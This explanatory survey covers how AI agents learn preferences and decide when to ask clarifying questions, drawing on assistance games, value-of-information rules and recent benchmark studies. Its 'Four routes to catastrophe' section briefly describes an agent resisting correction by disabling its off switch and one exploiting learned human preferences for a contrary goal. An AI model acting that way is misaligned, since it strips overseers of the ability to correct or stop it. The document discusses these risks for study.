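# Learning preferences and asking clarifying questions as a general skill of helpful AI agents

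## What it means for an agent to help by finding out what people want

An AI agent is a program that does work on someone's behalf, choosing one action after another and checking the results. Most of today's agents combine a language model with a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model information and runs the tools it calls. An agent can only help if it has some idea of what the person wants, and people seldom say all of it. The agent can ask about the rest, or it can infer it from their choices, actions, words or answers, which researchers call preference learning.

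Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the following example in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. Alice tells her household robot to bake a pie, then leaves for the office, where the robot cannot reach her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. If the robot guesses at random, it will make the wrong pie two times out of three. It can get the pie right by asking her when she comes home, but if it does nothing until then, she will have to wait for it to be made. It does better to make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, while she is out, and then ask about the filling and finish the pie when she returns.

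An agent can also learn what people want by watching them. Shah also describes a robot that sees someone collecting ingredients and fetches the mixing bowl unprompted. People don't have to answer questions, but their behavior is usually consistent with more than one preference. Quanta Magazine reports that a two-armed robot in a laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate. The robot could not tell from that alone whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. Newer algorithms let it learn the pattern after a few demonstrations, though a person could also have told it in one sentence.

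Getting someone the wrong pie does little harm, but an agent's other mistakes can be serious. Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design* (2025), a profile of the MIT computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives the examples of an assistant that emails sensitive information, pays a fraudulent invoice or shuts down a critical public service before its user notices. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also warns that a premature action may be irreversible, and says that human assistants naturally ask clarifying questions, while language-model agents still do this poorly.

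### Preferences, rewards and requests

Here, a preference is what a person would rather have, even if they have never said or thought of it. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people asked about self-driving cars would say they want the car to avoid collisions. They also want other things. A car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick, and Sadigh has been stuck behind one that stopped for something like a plastic bag.

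Designers traditionally give a machine a goal with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome or action is. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out and learns to repeat whatever scored well. Shah objects that a reward function written by hand has to be right in every situation that could arise, and no designer checks them all. Designers have repeatedly written reward functions that looked sensible and gotten high-scoring solutions that nobody wanted. One response is to treat the reward function as something only the person being helped knows, as in a model called an assistance game.

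Another response is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's responses and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This mostly teaches the model what raters in general like before it meets any particular user, so it can't reveal which pie Alice wants tonight. *Alignment between human and agent* (2025) describes the result as a polite, professional reply that often lacks what a knowledgeable friend would add, which is an effort to understand your intent and background, and perhaps a question. RLHF is still compatible with asking questions. Shah separates how people train a system from what the system does once it is running, and raters could well reward a model for asking about important things and guessing about trivial ones.

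An underspecified request leaves open something that affects which action would be right. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requests where information is ambiguous or missing about the goal (what the result should be), the context (which files, sources or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). One task originally asks for a precise count of lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user asks for a suitable summary, and in the version with a missing goal, the user names the file but not what to produce. Altered versions of other tasks leave out which source is authoritative for a sales report, or the rule that puts certain material off limits in a scheduling task.

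In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what real users leave out of their queries. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They then selected the conversations in which the researcher reworded the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Among those 176, 45% had left out the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population), 37% a technical term and 33% a preference about the answer itself. Because the study had only three users and selected conversations in which they reworded a query, these figures suggest what people tend to omit, but not how often they omit something.

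People sometimes leave details out of a request because they are in a hurry, don't know the technical term, or haven't yet worked out what they want. Schmidt Sciences reports that in experiments by Hadfield-Menell's team, people rarely arrived with a complete plan. They refined what they wanted during the conversation, often after learning what the agent could do.

A clarifying question is one the agent asks a person, before or while acting, to settle what they want. Huang and colleagues count requests for permission as clarifying questions, but not the agent's checks on its own work. An agent doesn't need to ask about everything it doesn't know, since it can often look up a missing fact itself.

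### A skill separate from knowledge

To bake Alice's pie, the robot has to know about ovens and pastry, and it has to find out which pie she wants. The central hypothesis is that helpfulness consists of knowledge of a domain and skill at finding out what someone wants, and that this skill can transfer between domains.

One way to test the hypothesis is to compare two agents that have equal knowledge of a new area of work, where neither has been trained to help. Only one has practised finding out what people want in other areas. The hypothesis predicts that this agent will serve people better. If it does, it has some domain-general helpfulness, which is the ability to find out what a person wants and act on it in areas of work it was not trained to help with. The agents need equal knowledge because otherwise one that simply knows more about kitchens, for example, would look like one that understands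 people.

Hadfield-Menell's method, GOOD (Goals from Open-Ended Dialogue), has the agent pause, list plausible goals, rank them by likelihood, ask the user, and act only once it is less uncertain. These steps make up most of the skill of finding out what people want, but an agent also has to judge the stakes and interpret the reply.

An agent must first notice its uncertainty, and agents often fail to. Wen and colleagues found that deep research agents struggle to recognise when a query lacks critical information. Even when they do, they often fill the gap with what they learned in training instead of asking. The resulting reports met users' original needs less well but were just as faithful to their cited sources, so a check for unsupported claims would not have caught the problem.

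Judging the stakes means deciding whether filling the gap is worth the time it would take. Shah would have the agent ask when the matter is important enough and guess when it isn't. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a test of coding agents on loosely worded instructions for running software systems, reports that the agents tended to act rather than ask, and that their choice barely depended on how much damage a mistake could do.

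Choosing a good question is hard because the answer has to affect what the agent does, and the person has to be able to give it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering, points out that surplus questions take the user effort to answer and may bring in irrelevant material that cancels out whatever the agent learned. Benchmarks have begun to reflect this. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, which penalises agents for asking too much as well as for failing to ask.

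The agent then has to interpret the answer and update its plan. If Alice says "whatever's easiest", she may want the option that takes the least work, or she may be declining to choose, and the robot has to decide which. Changing the plan is easy while there is only a crust, but much harder once the pie is in the oven. Since people's goals shift as they talk, the answer may also be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

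Skill is hard to separate neatly from knowledge. To notice that "bake a pie" leaves something open, you have to know that pies have fillings. Results from Huang and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the request left out the constraints, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full instructions. But they kept to the constraints in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 98.7% when the instructions were complete. This scoring is harsh because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them, but users do forget to mention rules, and a request without them looks complete. To suspect that something is missing, an agent would need to know enough about the domain to expect limits on what it may open or change. A willingness to ask may carry over to new domains more easily than a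 sense of when to ask.

### Three claims about the skill

Discussions of agents that ask tend to run together three claims:

- An agent asks well in one domain.
- The skill carries over to domains in which nobody trained the agent to help.
- An agent with the skill is less likely to cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

There is decent evidence that an agent can learn to ask well in one domain. *Assistance with large language models* describes an early example, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to answer clear questions directly and to query vague ones before answering. It answered more accurately than a version that could not ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to clarify, reports an agent that asked before answering on 85.6% of the vague instructions in the IN3 benchmark. On 83.95% of all instructions, vague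 and clear, the agent correctly judged whether it needed to ask. This second figure is more informative, because an agent that always asked would also score well on the first.

None of this shows that skill at asking transfers to new subjects. An agent may have learned what vague instructions look like in one benchmark, or that pies call for a question about fillings, without learning anything it could use on a tax return. Asking is also less stable than the word "skill" suggests, since it varies with the harness, the software around the model. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the same model asked in 31.8% of runs in its own maker's harness and 10.5% in another, where it tended to stop with a silent trial run instead. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when they gave agents incomplete instructions in four harnesses. On average, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the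 harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. If changing the harness can make a model ask two thirds less often, changing the subject might too, but only experiments can settle that.

Even if the skill does transfer, it could make agents more helpful without the gain in safety that Hadfield-Menell hopes humility of this kind will bring. Huang and colleagues estimated what would happen if every agent that asked a question had then performed as it did with complete instructions. When the instructions left out the goal, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When they left out the constraints, compliance rose only from 4.7% to 9.4%. So the agents' questions would mostly have helped them finish the work, and would have done little to keep them within limits. Better questions might change that, but they would only give the agent information about what people want, and things can go badly wrong even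 when an agent has that information.

### Four routes to catastrophe

The case for the safety claim depends on which of these routes one has in mind:

- The agent misreads the goal and does great damage while trying to help; *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can produce directly harmful behaviour.
- The agent resists correction, for instance by disabling its own off switch, because being stopped would leave its objective unmet.
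- The agent has a motive at odds with people's wishes and uses what it learns about them in its own service, like the AI in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that works out humanity's favourite colour in order to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.
- The agent faithfully serves a harmful user, having understood perfectly well what that user wants.

Shah's categories of risk overlap with this list. He separates accidents in which the system did not know it was doing something bad from accidents in which it did, and uses "alignment" only for the problem of preventing the second kind. A misread goal typically leads to the first kind and a contrary motive to the second. He counts the harmful user under misuse. He also names structural risks, such as competition that drives companies to cut corners on safety. These fall outside all four routes, and an agent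 cannot remove them by asking its user a question.

Asking questions helps most directly with the misread goal. Whether it also helps with resistance to correction depends partly on how one defines corrigibility, the usual word for an agent's readiness to let people correct, change or shut it down. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) took it to mean roughly being helpful and keeping the user in control, and argued that any strong version requires working out human values first. Shah replied that he thinks of it as wanting to help, combined with capabilities such as knowing that one could be wrong about what people value. On Shah's account, if an agent wants to help, part of what makes it ask good questions also makes it correctable.

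## Representing the goal as something the agent does not know

An agent can only plan around something it doesn't know if its model of the world represents that thing as unknown. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't represent uncertainty about the goal, because the system treats its reward function as correct. In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one reward function, which the agent has to maximise even though only the person knows it.

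Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built the game from these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in. One state might be that there is a crust on the counter and Alice is out.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do.
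- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what this person wants, and it stays fixed throughout the game.
- R is the reward function. Once θ is filled in, it gives a number for each combination of state and actions, and both players receive that number.
- P₀ is the prior, the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone has acted. Both players know it.
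- γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value.

Play begins with a random draw from P₀. The human sees θ, but the robot does not. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. Their shared goal is to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. R needs no bonus for teaching or asking questions, because both players already gain when the human teaches the robot and it learns to serve her better.

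The model takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act and infers the reward function that would explain their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that a robot that did this naively with your morning routine would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would make coffee for you while you washed your face. He treats cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the simplest case of a wider class of assistance games, though other researchers often use the two names interchangeably.

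Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can tell that she prefers staples but not by how much, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. One of each is her best choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. People who know that a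 robot is learning from them therefore have a reason to behave differently from how inverse reinforcement learning assumes they will.

### The pie as an assistance game

In the example of Alice's pie, Θ contains apple, blueberry and cherry, and each has a prior probability of one third. The robot can make a crust, fill and bake a pie, ask a question or wait. Suppose the crust takes an hour, filling and baking take another, and Alice gets home after one hour. The right pie is worth 1 when it is ready, a wrong pie is worth 0, and γ is 0.9 per hour.

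1. At the start the robot can't reach Alice, and it has no evidence about the filling. All three pies need the same crust, so it makes the crust.
2. Alice comes home after an hour and the robot asks which filling she wants. What she says depends on θ, so her answer shifts the robot's belief to one pie.
3. The robot adds that filling, and the pie is ready at the end of the second hour.

This plan is worth 0.81. A robot that guessed the filling would finish at the same time but be right only a third of the time, so its plan would be worth 0.27. Alice's answer is therefore worth 0.54, before subtracting anything for the inconvenience of asking her. A robot that did nothing until it could ask would make the right pie but finish an hour later, so its plan would be worth about 0.73.

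The robot can choose the best plan before it knows what Alice will say, because the plan has a branch for each possible answer. It treats asking the question as one more action, which is worth taking because of what the robot can do afterwards.

### Compared with reward learning

Reward learning uses one module to estimate the reward function and another to act on that estimate. Shah explained on TalkRL why he prefers assistance, drawing on his first-author paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Both approaches allow for uncertainty, since a reward learner can pass on a distribution over reward functions instead of a single guess. In reward learning, however, the acting module cannot make plans that depend on learning more later, and the estimating module has no information about which facts the plans will need.

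Human feedback during training could produce either kind of system, but *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, on the grounds that they account for interaction and for uncertainty about the user's goal.

The pie example shows how plans can depend on future answers, the first of three benefits that Shah claims for assistance. A reward learner cannot express "make the crust, then ask, then fill it" as a single plan, because one module handles asking and the other handles baking.

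The robot can also limit its questions to those that matter for its plans. Shah imagines a new household robot that tries to learn its owner's whole reward function. It asks what time she likes dinner, which is reasonable, but then asks what colour she would paint the house and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are about her preferences, so a module that only estimates rewards has no reason to skip the last one. A robot that combines learning with planning can work out that Martians probably aren't coming and put off the question unless they do.

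The remaining benefit is that the robot can learn from what someone does and help her during the same task. It can see a person collecting ingredients and fetch the mixing bowl a minute later, whereas a reward learner could watch her bake a whole cake and help with the next one. To help this early, the robot must already know enough about kitchens and what people tend to want, or its first guesses will be bad.

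A reward learner that updated its estimate after every step would recover some of this. It would fetch the bowl, and it might well make the crust, which is useful for every pie. But it would always plan as if its current estimate were final, so it would have no reason to leave the crust empty until Alice came home.

The two approaches are equivalent in what Shah calls two-phase communicative assistance, where the robot and the person exchange information first and the robot then acts with no further chance to ask. If Alice chose a filling before she left for work, a reward learner would do as well as an assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result for games in which the robot learns first and then works alone. When rewards are weighted sums, as with the office supplies, the robot's best policy in the second phase is to act as though θ equaled its average under the robot's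 belief.

Shah says that his paper compares ideal agents, which act optimally in the mathematical model, and doesn't deal with how to build them. An assistance game therefore makes the benefits possible, but a real assistant that plans badly could still do worse than a real reward learner.

### Reducing the game to a planning problem

Planning is hard even for one agent when part of the state is hidden. Researchers call this problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent usually keeps a belief, which is a probability for each thing the hidden part could be. Planning is much harder with two agents who see different things, because each may have to reason about everything the other could have seen. General methods can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

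Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games avoid the worst of this, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists what to do for each possible θ. The human then takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator's task is a single-agent POMDP, and its number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible θs, so a kitchen with 100 states and three possible pies would give 300. For any pair of policies in the original game, some coordinator policy does equally well.

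The robot therefore doesn't have to remember everything that has happened. In at least one optimal pair of policies, the robot's actions depend only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's actions depend only on those and θ itself.

The reduced problem is still hard because the robot has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold, and the coordinator has many rules to choose from. With ten possible actions and three pies, there are 10³, or 1,000, rules for Alice alone at each step. The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit this is infeasible, though they suggest the solutions might help train people to be better teachers. In practice Alice and the robot would have to develop matching habits without a coordinator, and they might not succeed.

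Planning around a hidden goal predates the assistance game. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process, and Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed it further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as dishes to cook or folders to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and her actions, but not the goal. She follows a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, so the assistant can treat her as part of its environment, which makes this a single-agent planning problem from the outset. The model leaves out teaching, because a person with a fixed policy can't change what she does to suit the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as the key difference from the assistance game.

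Fern and Tadepalli found that choosing the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, even when the person is fixed and the outcome of every action is fully predictable. This almost certainly rules out any method that is fast in every case. However, the proof relies on people whose actions reveal practically nothing about their goal until it is too late to help, and Fern and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

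They also studied a narrower model in which the person is competent on her own, accepts help when it is useful and loses nothing when it isn't. In this model, a simple short-sighted rule does worse than an assistant that knows the goal, but the gap is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures the initial uncertainty about the goal. They built assistants on more elaborate versions of the rule and tested them in two game-like environments with human subjects and on the task of finding folders on a computer. In all three, the assistants substantially reduced users' work and needed only modest computation.

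### The results of July 2026

Two papers from July 2026 give efficient methods with proofs for restricted kinds of assistance game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers a person and an assistant who interact over many short rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and takes one action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. They start with no common language, so the assistant has to learn what the person's actions mean.

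They measure success against the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The number of possible policy pairs is exponential, but efficient approximation methods exist for problems like this one, which have diminishing returns. An assistant's policy works like a menu that lists a response to each action the person might take. For any preference, the menu is worth as much as its best action-response pair, so adding another pair helps less the more the menu already offers.

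The resulting algorithms guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds and so becomes negligible per round. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person spell out a new policy for the assistant, the shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, the two shortfalls are 1,000 and 100, before constants and logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

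These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, one that changes her habits only rarely so that the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant must also see the reward after each round, as if Alice gave every pie an honest score. Preferences may differ from round to round, but their sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant's actions cannot influence what the person wants next. That excludes anyone who refines a goal after learning what the assistant can do. A long interaction under one fixed preference, like the one over Alice's pie, remains an open problem.

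*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) deals with longer tasks, but only those in which one action by the person can reveal her goal. In its example, a person and a robot are building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. One possible goal needs both new blocks at the side. The other, a taller shape, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

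Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side and puts hers there. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she would always do this if she wanted both at the side, and would do it half the time if she wanted the taller shape. If it gave her actual goal a probability of 20% beforehand, it now gives it 33%, so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. Putting her block on top would have convinced the robot that she wanted the taller shape. She therefore cannot get the shape she wants if the robot initially gives it a probability below one third.

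A robot does better if it expects the person to choose an action that shows her goal. If she had wanted the taller shape, she could have shown that by placing her block on top. She didn't, so the robot concludes that she wants both blocks at the side. As the robot assumes she is closer to perfectly rational, the probability it gives the right goal approaches 100%, whatever it was before.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable when every goal has its own signalling actions in this way and the person loses nothing by signalling. They prove that in these games one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole task. The time needed grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. They call the resulting robot corrigible because the person can always steer it with her next move, but this does not settle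 whether it would let her switch it off.

The theorem assumes perfectly rational players, and the block example tests it only with modelled people. Real people may not consider what the robot will infer when they choose their moves. Some games also fail the condition because a single action may be the best signal for two goals. Speech makes the condition easier to meet. While Alice is at the office, she has no action that tells the robot which pie she wants, but once she is home she can say "cherry", which takes almost no effort and fits only one of the three goals. A clarifying question can therefore help by giving the person an easy, unambiguous way to signal their goal.

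### What the designer has to supply

In all of these models, the designer has to provide a set of possible goals, a prior over them and a model of how the person behaves. The robot also needs a model of the domain so that it knows, for example, that the filling is hard to remove from a baked pie.

The robot can only learn goals that are in the set Θ. If Alice wants peach and Θ contains only apple, blueberry and cherry, peach has a probability of zero and no evidence can raise it. Even if she repeatedly says "peach", the robot will have to interpret it as an odd way of asking for one of the other three. A designer can list dishes or folders, but not everything a person might mean by "sort out my finances". A larger set also makes planning harder.

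The prior matters most when evidence is scarce, as the block example shows. The assistance game also assumes that both players know the prior, so Alice would have to know how likely her robot considers each goal before it has observed her. Fern and colleagues have the assistant estimate from experience how common each goal is.

Fern and colleagues start with a model in which the person acts close to optimally, and the assistant corrects it as it watches her. This kind of assumption can fail because people make mistakes and sometimes don't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out which options she likes. If Alice hasn't decided between apple and cherry, there is no fixed θ for the robot to discover. Her early choices may be experiments, and a robot that treats them as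 settled preferences will learn the wrong thing.

Fern and colleagues describe their framework as domain-independent because a developer doesn't have to script the help for each situation. The method of updating a belief and planning around it applies to both kitchens and tax returns, but someone has to supply new goals and a new prior for the tax return. An agent that is helpful across domains would have to come up with these itself. The model of the person may need less revision, since people probably hint, hesitate and change their minds in much the same way in both settings.

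## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait

Once an agent has a belief about what someone wants, it can work out whether a question is worth asking. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without it. The agent should ask when this value outweighs the drawbacks of asking, which include the person's time, the interruption and any delay. Alice's answer about the pie was worth 0.54, so the robot should ask her unless the drawbacks are greater than that.

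Decision theorists worked out this rule in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents in roughly this form:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

Here q is a question, y is a possible answer and P(y) is how likely the agent thinks that answer is. V(now) is the expected value of the agent's best action without asking, and V(after y) is the expected value of its best action after hearing y. The sum runs over all possible answers. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts on what it already believes.

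### A worked example

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old files in a folder. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that "old" means files nobody has opened for a year, and a 20% chance that it means drafts that have newer versions. Deleting the right files is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. There is no backup, so deleting the wrong files is worth −100.

1. If the agent acts on the likelier reading, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12. Its best option without asking is therefore to do nothing, which is worth 0.
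2. If the user gives a perfectly reliable answer, the agent deletes the right files under either reading and gets 10. The answer is worth 10 − 0 = 10.
3. Now suppose the answer is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because the user skims the question. There is a 74% chance that it supports the likelier reading. The agent is then 97% sure, and deleting is worth about 7. Otherwise the answer supports the other reading, but the agent is only 69% sure of it, so it leaves the files alone. The answer is worth 0.74 × 7.03, or 5.2.

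If there is a backup and a mistake loses only 5, acting on the likelier reading has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. A perfect answer would raise that to 10, so the answer is worth only 3.

| | A mistake costs 100 | A mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likelier reading | −12 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Value of a perfect answer | 10 | 3 |
| Value of an answer that is right 90% of the time | 5.2 | 1.5 |

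If interrupting the user carries a penalty of 4, the agent should ask before deleting when there is no backup and delete without asking when there is one. It is equally unsure of the user's meaning in both cases, so no rule based on confidence alone can get both right. For deleting to be better than doing nothing, the agent has to be 91% sure without a backup but only 33% sure with one.

If we leave out the time and trouble of asking, an answer never has negative expected value to an agent with accurate probabilities, because the agent could ignore it. An answer has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the person said.

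Agents usually estimate this value by looking only one question ahead, which can make them give up too early. If answers were right only 70% of the time, no single answer would make the agent sure enough to delete anything without a backup, so one question would be worth nothing and the agent would never ask. But two answers with independent errors would be worth 2.1 together, because the agent would be about 96% sure if both supported the likelier reading. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that their method has this limitation. Planning several questions ahead takes much more computation.

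### Where the probabilities come from

The example simply assumes the 80%, but a real agent has to estimate it. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, reviews several ways to get such estimates from a language model:

- The developer can prompt the model to state its confidence. This works with any model and adds little cost, but the numbers tend to be too high.
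- The developer can run the same request several times and measure disagreement. If eight runs out of ten pick the unopened files, that suggests 80%. Doing this at every step is slow and expensive, and a model that makes the same wrong assumption every time will show no disagreement at all.
- The model's own probabilities for each piece of text it writes can serve as a measure of doubt. Many commercial services don't reveal them, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that typos and text length can shift them.
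- A separate program can learn to predict when the model is wrong, sometimes from the model's internal activity. It needs labelled examples, and often access that only the model's developer has.

An agent can also be unsure for different reasons. Asking the user helps when the agent doesn't know which files the user means, while a test run helps when it knows which files but doubts that its command will select them. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these cases, so Matsnev prompts the agent for two numbers at each step. Action confidence is how likely the next action is to help, given the agent's current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if it leaves open something the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent has to ask the user if request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher.

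To test this, Matsnev took tasks from an online shopping benchmark and a text-based household benchmark and removed details from half of them. If an agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instructions. Five models attempted 100 tasks per benchmark with each method. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were about incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks it asked about. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 0.68 with the two numbers and 0.39 with a single confidence score. On the shopping tasks, the averages were 0.46 and 0.18.

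Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helped, but the results are still weak. Half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would score an F1 of about 0.67. The new method barely beat that on household tasks and fell well short of it on shopping tasks, where only 49% of its decisions about whether to ask were correct. Models also differed widely in how often they asked. GLM-4.7 asked questions on 82.9% of the incomplete shopping tasks and GPT-5.1 on 10.5%, although both were instructed to be meticulous about anything left open.

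The threshold didn't carry over well between models either, evidently because the same stated uncertainty means different things in different models. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48.4% to 3.7%, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp had its best F1 at the higher setting.

GPT-5.1's action confidence exceeded its success rate with every method on every benchmark, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. Such overconfidence can reverse the decision about the files. If an agent was 95% sure of its reading but should have been only 80% sure, it would expect deletion to be worth 4.5 when it is really worth −12.

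Estimating doubt may also distract the agent from its task. Across all models and benchmarks, agents completed 28.6% of tasks when they reported one confidence score and 27.0% when they reported both numbers. Matsnev thinks the extra assessment uses up reasoning the agent needed for the task. The average difference is small and could be partly due to chance, although GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of realistic website tasks fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

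### How well the rule works

Dong and colleagues had a model list its beliefs as probabilities, propose questions, predict the possible answers, and estimate how each would change its decision. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task:

- In 20 Questions, the agent identified one of 100 animals. A correct guess was worth 1.
- In medical diagnosis, it chose among 15 conditions, using material from real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct diagnosis was worth 10.
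- In flight booking, it saw five of a user's past choices and predicted which of three new flights that user would prefer.
- In e-commerce, it had to buy a product after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request.

Each question usually carried a penalty of 0.01 or 0.05. The comparison methods were to never ask, ask a fixed number of questions, ask until confidence reached a set level, or let the model judge whether it had enough information.

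The rule helped most on the flight task. GPT-4.1 scored 0.17 without asking questions and 0.36 when it used the rule to decide when to ask, which took about 1.5 questions on average. An agent that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to do as well. In shopping, asking about three questions raised the score only from 0.54 to 0.63, and with a penalty of 0.05 per question, not asking at all was slightly better.

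Dong and colleagues combined the animal and medical tasks into one score, equivalent to ten animal games plus one diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 using the rule and 11.49 using the best confidence threshold, but it scored 14.40 when it always asked the maximum of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.05, the rule scored 9.07 and the best fixed number of questions scored 8.30.

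Two conversations show why stakes matter. In an animal guessing game, the agent using the rule settled on an alpaca after eight questions, with only 55% confidence. A 90% threshold would have required nine more questions to reach the same answer. In a medical case, that threshold would have stopped the agent after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The agent using the rule kept asking because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, and it changed its diagnosis to constipation after 13 questions.

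Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show at least five settings where a simpler method scored higher, three of them narrowly. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, Gemini scored −0.96 on the combined task, worse than never asking. An agent with accurate probabilities should not do worse on average by following the rule, so Gemini's estimates were probably wrong. The models' confidence was less accurate in medical diagnosis, where accuracy matters more, than in the animal game.

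Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extended the approach to goals and questions written in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want, score how well each fits the conversation, and simulate how the user would answer a question. They tested it on a household benchmark in which the agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked, but only when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without these examples, it roughly tied with that agent while asking about one eleventh as many questions.

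These results come from simulated users played by language models. REVOIR also performed fairly well when its model of the user was inaccurate, but nobody knows yet how well it would work with real people, who can get bored or change the subject.

### Alternatives to asking

The agent may be able to look up what the user means by "old files" in a retention policy or an earlier message. If such a record were right 90% of the time, checking it would be worth 5.2 in the example without a backup, and the agent could do so without bothering the user. A perfect answer from the user would then be worth only about 3 more if the record supported the likelier reading, but 10 more if it supported the other. When asking a question carries a penalty of 4, the agent should check the record first and ask only if it supports the less likely reading.

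The agent can also take a step that is easy to undo. If it moves the files to a holding folder for a month, the harm from a mistake might fall from 100 to 5, which turns the dangerous version of the task into the safe one. This only works if the user notices the mistake within the month. Not every task allows it, since nobody can unsend an email after the recipient has read it.

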